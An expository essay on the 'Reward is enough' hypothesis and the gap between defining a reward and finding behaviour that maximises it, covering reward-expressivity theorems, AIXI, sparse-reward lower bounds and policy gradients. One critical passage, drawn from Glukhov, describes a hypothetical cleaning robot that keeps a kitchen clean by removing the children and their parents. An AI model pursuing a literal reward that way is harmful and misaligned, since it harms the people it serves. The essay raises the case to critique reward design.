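# The gap between telling an agent to maximise reward and explaining how it finds a way to do so

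## What does the claim that reward is enough say, and what does it leave open?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards behaviour that earned more. A reward is a number that measures success at a task. The idea came partly from psychology, where experimenters had long trained rats and pigeons with food, and engineers now use it to build programs that play board games, control robots and solve mathematical problems. The designer of such a program chooses the reward, which determines which outcomes count as success but not how the agent will find successful behaviour. Finding behaviour that earns a high reward, among everything the agent could do, is the search problem.

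In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind argued that the pursuit of reward can account for intelligence in both animals and machines. Some critics dispute their claims about goals and rewards, and some object to what they say, or leave out, about search.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts on square 3 of a corridor with five squares, numbered 1 to 5. Its charging dock is on square 5. Square 1 is the top of a staircase, and the robot will fall if it reaches it. At each time step, the robot moves one square left or right.

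The agent is the program that decides where to move. Everything else, including the robot's own wheels, is the environment. Silver and colleagues also count an agent's body as part of its environment. Each move is an action, and one complete run from square 3 to either end of the corridor is an episode. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the dock and 0 for everything else. Its return is the total reward over the episode, which here is either 1 or 0.

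A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. The robot might toss a fair coin at every step, or it might always go right. A value function estimates the return to expect from a given situation or action. If the robot tosses a coin, square 3 has a value of 1/2, by symmetry. Square 4 has a value of 3/4, because half the time the robot steps onto the dock and half the time it moves back to square 3, where its chances are even. In an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Richard Sutton, one of the four authors, described a game-playing program's value function as its intuitive sense of how well it is doing, and its policy as its intuitive sense of what to do.

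The usual symbol for a policy is π, and J(π) stands for its expected return:

J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here R₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the last step of the episode, and E means the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. The objective is to choose the policy with the highest J(π). Tossing a coin gives the robot a J of 0.5. Going right with probability 0.8 at every step gives about 0.94, and always going right gives 1, which is the most it can get. (For tasks that never end, researchers use an average reward per step, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less.)

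The formula only ranks policies. It contains no procedure for getting from the coin-toss policy to the one that always goes right.

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first pretrain a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. They then train it further by RL on verifiable rewards. An automatic check computes these rewards, based for example on whether a final answer is correct or software passes its tests. Here the model is the agent, each piece of text it writes is an action, and one attempt at a problem is an episode.

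### Squirrels and pebbles

AI researchers have often given each ability its own goal, such as parsing sentences for language or labelling objects for vision. Silver and colleagues propose that one goal is enough for all these abilities. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that we can understand intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment".

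A squirrel whose reward is to be less hungry has to tell good nuts from bad ones, collect them in wind and snow, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It also has to bluff other squirrels about the hiding places so that they don't steal the nuts. It needs memory and social skill to eat, even though it isn't rewarded for either.

The reward can be much more trivial than food. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. It will do better if it can recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches, and better still if it understands how tides move pebbles. To collect very many, it might have to persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, or found a company. Silver and colleagues use the example to answer the worry that only a carefully designed reward could lead to general intelligence. They think almost any reward would do, because the difficulty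 that makes intelligence necessary comes from the world rather than the reward.

"Reward is enough" proposes that an agent would acquire language even if it were not rewarded for language directly, because an agent that understands a warning or can give an order will collect more reward, whatever that reward is for. The paper sets aside the weaker claim that a designer could obtain grammar by rewarding an agent for every grammatical sentence, which would prove little. Slides for a McGill University course describe the paper as a "thought experiment" on whether the pursuit of reward could serve as a single overarching formulation of the problem.

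Three claims are easy to confuse. The oldest, Sutton's reward hypothesis, is that we can express any goal we have for an agent as a reward to maximise. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that behaviour which maximises reward in a rich world must show intelligence. The third, which this report calls the learning conjecture, is that an agent working by trial and error will in practice find such behaviour. Someone could accept everything about the squirrel and the pebbles and still doubt the learning conjecture, just as "always go right" is the best policy in the corridor whether or not any robot discovers it.

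### Can we write every goal as a reward?

The reward hypothesis is the only one of these claims that mathematicians have been able to state precisely. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, no Markov reward exists. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation, not on earlier history. One example of such a task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

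A smaller example shows why. An agent moves back and forth between two rooms and can push or pull in each. Its task is to push in one room and pull in the other, and it doesn't matter which room is which. A reward that makes both of these policies best has to make pushing and pulling equally good in each room. But then pushing in both rooms is equally good too, and the task rules that out.

When Abel and colleagues drew tasks at random in environments with a handful of situations and actions, they found that in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward if there is one and reports failure if there is none.

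Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of lotteries over histories. Four of their five conditions are the classic axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the ranking either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
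- Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with some other lottery C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The remaining condition is new. Take any two histories and put the same extra step t in front of both. The strength of the preference between them must then change by a fixed factor γ(t), somewhere between 0 and 1, whatever the two histories are. Bowling and colleagues call this temporal γ-indifference. They proved that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions, and they published a formal version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean. The worth u of a history h with a step t in front of it is then

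u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

or, in words, the reward for that step plus the discounted worth of everything after it.

The push-and-pull task breaks the new condition, because what is good in one room depends on what the agent did in the other. If the agent's earlier action is added to the description of its situation, an ordinary reward is then enough. Other goals break the older axioms. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the expected number of accidents under a fixed limit can violate both independence and continuity.

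The reward hypothesis therefore holds only for a well-defined class of goals. This does little to weaken the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which needs only some reward, not a reward for every goal. A hungry squirrel needs its memory whether or not a reward can be written for walking in a straight line. The theorems also don't help with learning. Abel and colleagues note that reward both defines the task and provides "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it, and they explicitly leave the second role for later work.

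### What the authors promise about learning

"Reward is Enough" says very little about how an agent would find a way to maximise reward, and openly describes its main hypothesis as "agnostic to the nature of the agent". It defines a good agent as one that does in fact maximise reward well, perhaps using algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. The hypothesis is therefore a conditional claim that if something maximises reward in a rich world, it will show intelligence. It leaves open whether anything will succeed in maximising reward.

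"Reward is enough" offers an argument and a conjecture about how an agent could find a way to maximise reward. The argument is that learning from experience is the most natural and general way to do so, since a long-lived agent in a complicated world will meet more situations than any designer can prepare it for. If the agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its return, it must eventually develop every ability that its environment repeatedly requires. But this assumes that the agent can always find the next improvement, which is the search problem that needs explaining.

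Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. They make no guarantee about sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. How fast abilities emerge and how far they develop will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into it. They accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Their evidence is a short list of successes, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, and they grant that all of these were achieved in environments far narrower than the world an animal faces. They do not address how an agent can best learn to maximise reward, which they call the central question of the field.

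"Reward is enough" also makes two less conspicuous admissions. The first is that some knowledge has to be in place before learning starts. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, and the paper leaves it to evolution, or to a machine's designer, to provide what experience cannot. The second is that learning from long or endless streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. Many natural rewards provide none; the robot in the corridor gets no feedback until the episode ends. In reply to the worry that a single number carries too little information, the paper notes that an agent can also learn from its observations, but it offers this as a help and not as proof that learning will be quick.

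In the AIhub interview, the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked Sutton whether the paper should have explained how an agent makes models of its world. Sutton said it could not, because the paper was about the problem, not methods for solving it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." That claim is more modest than the paper's abstract, which suggests that powerful RL agents could be a solution to artificial general intelligence. Readers of the abstract had some reason to expect more on how such agents would learn.

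### Is the argument circular?

Roitblat (2021), in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, thinks that *Reward is enough* assumes the problem is already solved. His charge rests on three of the paper's statements: that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that success at a goal is measured by how much reward one gets. Taken together, these explain the ability to maximise reward by the ability to maximise reward. Roitblat compares this to the candidate in Molière's play who explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

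The charge that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is true by definition seems right for the word "intelligence". Sutton nearly concedes this in the interview, where he calls anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward intelligent "almost by definition". But the hypothesis also covers memory, perception and language, and nobody defines memory as the maximisation of reward. Whether a squirrel could stay fed without remembering where it hid its food is an empirical question, and the answer could have been yes.

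Roitblat's better point is that "Reward is enough" gives a plausible story for each ability, consistent with reward maximisation, but does not test it against other explanations. Some traits are by-products. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin illustrated this with the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice, which are there because the architect wanted arches, not because anyone wanted triangles to decorate. An ability might likewise come along with something else that an animal needed.

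B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist, tried to explain human speech by its history of reinforcement. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that one can always suppose afterwards that some reward must have produced whatever a person said. Roitblat sees the same weakness in the 2021 paper, and so does Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*. Silver and colleagues had tried to forestall the comparison with behaviourism by saying that an RL agent, unlike the subject of a behaviourist theory, may construct and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists allowed for internal states but gave them a minor role, which seems historically fair. The comparison does not make the hypothesis false, but it does mean that Silver and colleagues should say which observations would count against it, and they do not.

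### The kitchen robot and the spider

Silver and colleagues give another example, a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. They say it must have perception, memory, language and enough social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot needs none of these, because it could keep the kitchen clean for good by getting rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents.

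This seriously weakens the claim that an agent must have the abilities listed in "Reward is enough", since the behaviour that earns the most reward may not use them. It weakens the hypothesis less. A robot that emptied a house against the will of its residents would need a good deal of perception and planning, and the paper never promises that the intelligence it describes will be welcome. The example shows that "cleanliness" was a poor statement of what the family wanted. A designer can write the missing constraints into the reward, as Glukhov allows, but then a person has done much of the thinking. Glukhov also doubts that the robot could learn such constraints for itself, because it would have to learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. That is an objection to the learning conjecture, and the paper's suggestion that people can provide feedback does not meet it, because the feedback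 would arrive after the harm had happened.

Glukhov also argues that costs and benefits often have no common unit. Someone who thinks that two outcomes cannot be compared at all, not even as equally good, rejects completeness, and by the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, no single reward can then represent that person's goal. Merely finding the comparison hard is not a reason to reject completeness.

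Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, asks whether the hypothesis that reward is enough concerns evolution or learning within a lifetime. Evolution can be seen as a very slow maximiser of reproductive success, while animals learn during their lives partly from a reward signal in the brain that involves dopamine. Byrnes finds the hypothesis trivial if it concerns evolution, since evolution plainly did produce perception and language. If it concerns learning within a lifetime, Byrnes thinks it is mostly false of real brains, because different parts of the brain learn from different signals. A songbird, for instance, has one reward for singing well and another for choosing to practise.

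Byrnes uses an imaginary man called Ned to show why a brain needs more than one learning signal. Ned's whole brain learns from a single rule, which is to change whatever led to a very bad outcome. He goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The rule makes him less keen on camping there, which is useful, but it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to recognise the moving black shape as a spider. The parts of a brain responsible for perception need to learn from something other than reward, such as how well they predict the next sensation.

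"Reward is enough" partly answers this objection. It suggests that evolution may explain the brain a baby starts with, while trial and error explains how the baby acquires adult abilities. It also allows an agent to divide its task into parts, such as predicting values, building a model of the world and planning. Byrnes anticipates the reply that a system with many parts would still be RL, and objects only that neither the paper nor its title reads that way. Given that reply, the two sides are fairly close on the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They still differ on how much a designer has to build in besides the reward, which matters for the learning conjecture.

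### Where does new behaviour come from?

Glukhov distinguishes optimising from inventing, using the example of sending messages over a noisy channel. If the sender repeats each message N times, the chance of an error falls in proportion to fᴺ, where f is less than 1, while the penalty for transmission grows in proportion to N. The payoff has the form −αfᴺ − βN, where α is the weight on errors and β the penalty for one transmission. An agent can find the N that maximises this payoff by trying different numbers. With a block code, the sender instead transmits the data once, along with a short summary such as a parity check, and the receiver uses the summary to repair errors. This requires far less transmission than repetition, but an agent can't arrive at it by adjusting N. Glukhov concludes that agents trained on a single reward can improve things but that inventions are human creations.

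The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. An agent that can change only N will never send a parity check. If it could change what it sends, it could use block codes and earn more reward, but whether it would ever try one is again the search problem.

Roitblat writes, "Rewards select among available alternatives but they cannot create those alternatives." A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. In evolution, mutation and recombination supply the variants that selection acts on. In RL so far, designers supply the actions, and for AlphaZero they also supplied the rules of the game and a method for searching through moves. Even the classic animal experiments relied on behaviour that reward had not created. Psychologists trained pigeons to peck a lit key for grain, but only noticed many years later that a pigeon in a dark box will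 peck a lit key with no reward at all.

Silver and colleagues accept that innate knowledge and built-in assumptions matter. They say that an agent can find behaviour very different from anything in existing data by interacting with the world, but they do not explain how it comes to try that behaviour for the first time. In the corridor, the designer gave the robot two moves but not the sequence "right, right". A robot that chooses each move by tossing a coin will still open about a quarter of its episodes with that sequence, and the reward can then make the sequence more common. In this sense, trial and error produces something new. But a robot that starts out always going left falls down the stairs and receives 0 in every episode, so it can learn nothing from the reward.

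## Why does stating a goal not yield a way to reach it?

Defining the best policy is not enough to find it, though this is easy to miss with the robot in the corridor, where the best policy is obvious. "The policy with the highest expected return" describes a policy in the way that "the tallest person in Norway" describes a person. Someone fits that description, but it is little help in finding them.

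### Perfect chess

In chess, defining the best move is far easier than finding it, even though nothing about the game is hidden. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the game ended, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Together with the rules, this reward determines the best move in every position. In principle, one can find that move by working backwards from finished games, whose results are known. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Anything else is a draw. The procedure requires no understanding of chess, and a patient child could carry it out for noughts and crosses.

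Nobody can choose chess moves by examining every possible game. If each position offers about 30 legal moves and a game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, there are 30⁸⁰, or about 10¹¹⁸, possible games. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about 10¹⁰⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A program can skip many lines of play and avoid re-examining positions, which often recur across games, but no known shortcut reduces the work enough to make the search feasible.

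Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that chess, Go and backgammon would all be trivial with infinite computing power. But Hutter (2003) writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a program that looks ahead by brute force for a reasonable time is "a very poor player". Good programs also need a way to judge positions they can't play out to the end, and the definition of perfect play doesn't provide one.

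Silver and colleagues allow for limits of this kind. Their agent has a bounded memory and acts in real time, so a lion may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run. The target becomes the best behaviour such an agent could manage, which is more realistic than perfect play. But this too defines a target without explaining how to find behaviour that meets it.

### A formula for the best agent

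Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would not by itself let anyone program a car to drive or a robot to survive in the wild, because nobody has stated those problems precisely. He proposes to state them using AIXI, a formal agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments, meaning those that some computer program could simulate. Unlike a chess player, who knows the rules of the game, AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment.

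At each time t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. It looks m steps ahead. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice of action as

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{oₜrₜ} … max_{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ_{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q that, when fed the agent's actions, outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question. ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

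1. Consider every program that reproduces the agent's whole experience so far and then continues with some possible future.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so that every extra bit of length halves the weight. Simple explanations therefore count for more.
3. Multiply the total reward in each possible future by the combined weight of the programs that produce it.
4. Work backwards from the last step, as in chess. At each step, add up over everything the environment might do (Σ), and choose the action with the highest total (max).

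Suppose the robot in the corridor doesn't know which end has the dock, and only two programs fit its experience. One is 100 bits long and puts the dock on the right; the other is 103 bits long and puts it on the left. The shorter program gets 2³ = 8 times as much weight, so AIXI goes right. If it reaches square 5 and receives no reward, the shorter program's prediction was false, and that program drops out of the sum.

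In theory, this one line deals with the whole search problem. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI handles credit assignment by planning over long-term consequences. It also explores without being told to, because an action that reveals something likely to lead to more reward later already has a higher expected reward. It stops exploring when it has nothing useful left to learn. The paper describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, although another agent may do better in a particular environment.

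AIXI also needs very little data to predict well. Veness and colleagues show that the total expected squared error of its predictions over all time is at most K·ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true environment. Hutter deliberately separated this data efficiency from computing time. For example, deciphering a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used code, requires finding the two prime factors of a very large number. A program that tries every possibility is short, so AIXI could learn to decipher messages from very little experience. The program would take an extremely long time to run, but AIXI's formula does not count running time.

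### Why nobody can run AIXI

Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs reproduce the agent's experience. Running a program doesn't always settle this, because it may run forever without producing the next symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell all such programs from ones that are merely slow, so AIXI is incomputable.

AIXI, as usually defined, is not computable even in the weak sense that an algorithm could keep improving its answer and eventually arrive at the right action, without anyone being able to tell when it had arrived. Hutter thought in 2003 that it was, but Leike and Hutter proved otherwise in 2015. One obstacle is ties. If two actions are equally good, either will do, but no algorithm can reliably detect that they are equal, and its estimates of which is better may keep changing for ever. The other obstacle is that, for an agent with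 no fixed lifespan, the usual definition of value considers only futures in which the agent survives for ever. Leike and Hutter avoided both obstacles by changing the definition of value and accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best. An algorithm for this version eventually settles on an action, but it does not indicate when its current answer has become reliable.

Hutter also designed a version that always finishes, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXItl searches all proofs up to some length, keeps the programs it can prove never overestimate, runs them all and takes the action with the highest estimate. Each action takes on the order of t·2^l steps. With l = 100, about the length of a 12-letter word in a text file, there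 are about 10³⁰ programs to run. At a billion billion programs per second, one action would take 40,000 years. Hutter notes that the search for proofs beforehand would typically take far longer.

Veness and colleagues, one of whom was David Silver, built the first approximation that runs on an ordinary computer. In place of all programs, they used a family of simple predictors that look only at the last few dozen bits of experience. In place of a complete look-ahead, whose cost grows exponentially with the number of steps, they sampled possible futures at random. Their agent learned several small tasks almost perfectly, starting with no knowledge of the rules:

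| Task | Actions taken while learning | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rewarded square in a row of four, without seeing where it is | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Find the rewarded corner of a 4 × 4 grid, without seeing where it is | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Play noughts and crosses against an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Play poker with a pack of three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

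The agent also learned to play a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only its immediate surroundings, though it never learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. These were good results for 2009, since the same program could learn all of these games without modification. But the approximation gave up much of what made AIXI attractive. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. AIXI's automatic exploration also required too much computation, so they had to make the agent take random actions instead.

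AIXI and the earlier agents with similar guarantees all build a model of their environment. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent that only predicts its own return and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They proved that it gets arbitrarily close to optimal in the limit of endless experience, provided the correct predictor is already among those it considers. Genewein and colleagues, whose co-authors include Hutter, acknowledge that practical algorithms that scale remain hard to find. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits on what any engine can do but does not explain how to build one.

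### A lock with a trillion combinations

Faster machines alone may not close the gap, because a shortage of experience can be as serious as a shortage of computing power, as the example of a combination lock shows.

Imagine a lock with four buttons. An episode consists of 20 presses, and exactly one sequence of 20 opens the lock and earns a reward of 1. Every other sequence earns 0, and the lock gives no other response. The number of sequences is

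4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. An agent that never tries the same sequence twice has to work through half of them, about 550 billion, to have an even chance of opening the lock. At 20 presses per episode, that comes to 11 trillion presses. A simulator running at a million presses per second would need about four months. If the code were 40 presses long, it would need about 770 billion years.

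The reward describes success perfectly, and the best policy is easy to carry out once known. But until the agent first opens the lock, a sequence with 19 correct presses earns the same reward as one with none. If the lock clicked after each correct press, the goal and the best policy would stay the same, but the agent could find the code one press at a time, with at most four tries for each, in no more than 80 episodes.

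Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this cost in the worst case. Their theorem covers deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same results. Let A be the number of actions available at each step and T the number of steps in an episode. They count how many steps an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of returning the best policy. One algorithm always manages with

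T·⌈Aᵀ/2⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. For every algorithm, there is also some environment in which it needs at least T·(⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1), which is just one episode fewer.

The first part of the proof considers an agent that puts all Aᵀ sequences in a random order, tries the first half of them and returns the best one it finds. The chance that a best sequence was in that half is at least 1/2.

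The argument for the second half uses Aᵀ locks that look identical but have different codes, one for each possible sequence. In its first episode, an algorithm has to behave the same way with every lock, because nothing yet distinguishes them. If it earns 0, it rules out one code, but the remaining locks still look the same, so the next episode also rules out at most one. After k failures, it has to give the same final answer for all the remaining locks, and that answer can be right for at most one. It therefore succeeds with at most k + 1 of the Aᵀ locks, so k must be at least Aᵀ/2 − 1 for it to succeed with half of them. Random choices don't help, because the argument applies to each way they could turn out.

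The proof doesn't limit how much the algorithm can compute, so it applies to AIXI too. This seems at odds with Veness and colleagues' remark that AIXI will "rapidly learn an accurate model of the environment" and then act optimally. The error bound is still correct. If a lock takes 140 bits to describe, AIXI's total squared error can't exceed about 97, however long it presses buttons. But an agent that expects every sequence to fail is right nearly every time, so it can predict the lock almost perfectly without getting any closer to opening it.

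Partial rewards can also mislead. Kim and Lee describe a lock that gives a small reward to anyone who starts with a wrong button. Suppose this reward is 0.3, completing the code earns 1, and the agent has learned from watching a clumsy predecessor who completed the code only 15% of the time after a correct start. A correct start then appears to be worth 0.15, so the agent usually presses a wrong button for the 0.3, even though it could complete the code.

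The theorem describes the worst case, and most tasks are easier than a lock that gives no feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues found that many standard test games are far easier than this worst case, which they explain with a measure called the effective horizon. Some locks show an agent how far it has got, and an agent that explores deliberately can open those quickly. In both cases, the search is easier because the agent can use something in the environment.

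### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved a more general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997. It concerns objective functions, which assign a score to every candidate solution, much as J assigns an expected return to every policy. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the theorem for search methods that make no random choices, never try the same candidate twice and learn about a candidate only by trying it. Any two such methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions, however one measures performance.

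With three candidates and scores of either 0 or 1, there are eight possible objective functions. A method that tries candidate 1 and then candidate 2 finds a score of 1 in six of the eight cases. So does a method that tries 3 and then 1. Choosing the second candidate based on the first score doesn't help, because among all eight functions, an untried candidate is equally likely to score 0 or 1, whatever the others scored.

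One objection to the No Free Lunch theorem is that real-world problems are not drawn evenly from all possible functions, almost all of which are noise. Structure is rare in a random draw. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that the chance of a random string of bits having a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is less than one in 500,000. *When and Why* quotes Hutter, who called the theorem a "myth" with little practical importance, because we don't usually want to find the maximum of white noise.

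Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state when the theorem applies to a smaller set of equally likely functions. The set has to be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling a function's scores among the candidates in any way gives another function in the set. They think practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. The silent locks do meet it, since moving the reward to a different sequence makes another lock. Averaged over all codes, every method that avoids repetition therefore needs about 550 billion episodes, and no method needs fewer.

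So the objection succeeds against the theorem as a description of the real world, but it doesn't tell anyone how to search. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the point that even if some problems are more common than others, that alone does not show which algorithm to use. Suppose that people who set locks like easy codes, such as the same button 20 times. An agent that tries repetitive codes first will often succeed within four episodes. One that leaves them until last will do worse than an agent that guesses blindly. All three agents have the same reward and face the same distribution of codes. They differ only in their assumptions about which codes are likely, which the reward did not supply.

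*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure, and that the built-in tendencies of neural networks suit that structure well. This plausibly explains why the same kind of network works on so many tasks. But the fit comes from the network's design, and a network with good built-in assumptions about what the world looks like may still lack good assumptions about which actions to try.

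Even AIXI depends on its assumptions. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an example from Leike and Hutter called the dogmatic prior. The agent starts with a strong belief that if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy, it will receive 0 reward forever. As long as the policy earns it some reward, the agent has no reason to depart from it, so it never finds out that the belief is false and may do very badly, even though it maximises expected reward given its beliefs.

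Hutter gives the more practical example of a robot that stops for good if it lets its battery run flat. Like the newborn gazelle, it has no chance to learn first, so it needs some built-in abilities, "which may not be that rudimentary at all". Silver and colleagues worry that the assumptions researchers make to speed up learning may sidestep difficulties that any broadly capable intelligence has to face. That is a good reason to avoid narrow assumptions, but not to do without assumptions altogether, because an agent that has none does no better than blind guessing.

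### Explaining an ability by its purpose

Defenders of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can reply that it was meant to explain why agents have the abilities they do, not to provide a search method. Biologists often explain a trait by what it does for the animal. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and we can understand this without knowing how an embryo builds one. Silver and colleagues defend their hypothesis in these terms. Saying that an animal's visual system has the goal of telling crocodiles from logs describes what the system does, while saying that the animal avoids being eaten explains why it needs to tell them apart.

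I think this reply works for the hypothesis about intelligence, and we can use such explanations to make predictions. If squirrels remember places because they hide food, then related animals that hide more food should, other things being equal, remember places better. Anyone who knows that a strong chess player wants to win can predict that the player will take a checkmate in one move, without knowing anything about how the player thinks.

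But the biologist's explanation relies on a mechanism. The usefulness of hearts explains why they exist only because natural selection preserved the variations that led to them. The biologist also starts from an animal that already has a heart. Many traits would be useful to animals that have never evolved them, so usefulness alone is a poor guide to which traits will evolve.

We can often work out from the reward and the environment what a successful agent must be able to do, but not how long it will take to learn, which of several equally good strategies it will adopt or how it will fail if it falls short. Any agent that earns the full reward on the silent lock must have made the right 20 presses, but whether any agent ever does so depends on how it searches and how many episodes it gets.

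## When does random trial and error find the reward?

The simplest way to search is to act at random and do more of whatever earns reward. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the most widely used RL algorithms explore in roughly this way. Although this approach has no realistic chance of opening the silent lock, these algorithms succeed on many tasks.

### How a reward changes a policy

A policy depends on adjustable numbers, written together as θ. A neural network may have billions of them, while the robot in the corridor needs only one, its probability p of going right. Policy-gradient methods change θ in the direction that raises the expected return J fastest. To find that direction, let P(τ) be the probability that the policy produces an episode τ, and R(τ) the return of that episode. Then J is the sum of P(τ)R(τ) over all possible episodes, and its gradient (its slope with respect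 to each number in θ) is

∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

The middle step uses the rule that ∇log P equals ∇P divided by P. It turns the gradient into an average over episodes, which the agent can estimate by playing some. P(τ) is a product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each result. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's part drops out because it does not depend on θ. The agent can therefore follow the gradient without knowing how its environment works. After each episode it makes the update

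θ ← θ + η (R − b) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t. The learning rate η sets the size of the change, and b is a baseline, such as the average return so far. Actions from an episode that went better than the baseline become more likely, and actions from a worse one become less likely. Subtracting b reduces noise but leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the average of ∇log P is the gradient of a constant, which is 0.

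In the corridor, each step right adds 1/p to the sum, and each step left subtracts 1/(1 − p). If the robot chooses each step by tossing a coin, p is 0.5 and these changes are +2 and −2. An episode that ends at the dock has two more steps right than left, so its sum is 4, and one that ends on the stairs has a sum of −4. With a baseline of 0.5, a success gives 0.5 × 4 = 2 and a fall gives −0.5 × −4 = 2. At a learning rate of 0.05, either result therefore raises p by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises the chance of reaching the dock from 50% to 69%.

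Suppose that every episode earns the same return c. The average update is then 0, because it equals (c − b) times the average of ∇log P, which is 0. If the baseline b also equals c, every individual update is 0. This holds whether c is the best possible return or the worst. For the same reason, a language model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from those attempts.

Rare success is almost as bad as none. A robot that moves right 1% of the time reaches the dock about once in 9,800 episodes, and every update before the first success is 0. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) considers a long chain of situations in which only one of four actions leads towards the reward. If the policy chooses that action less than a quarter of the time in every situation, the exact gradient for a 600-step chain, computed without sampling error, is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹. The gradient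 is this small because the policy is so unlikely to reach the reward, whereas a tiny gradient usually means that a policy is close to the best one nearby.

### Taking a random action now and then

Other algorithms, such as the DQN algorithm that DeepMind used to play Atari video games, choose between actions by comparing their estimated values, known as Q-values. An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never discover that another was better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

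Suppose the robot wrongly rates left above right on every square, and ε is 0.1. Half of its random moves are to the right, so it goes right 5% of the time and reaches the dock about once in 360 episodes. This is frequent enough to correct its estimates. If it needed ten consecutive steps to the right, it would succeed about once in ten trillion attempts. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) calls epsilon-greedy "quite ineffective" when rewards are sparse, and gives the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example.

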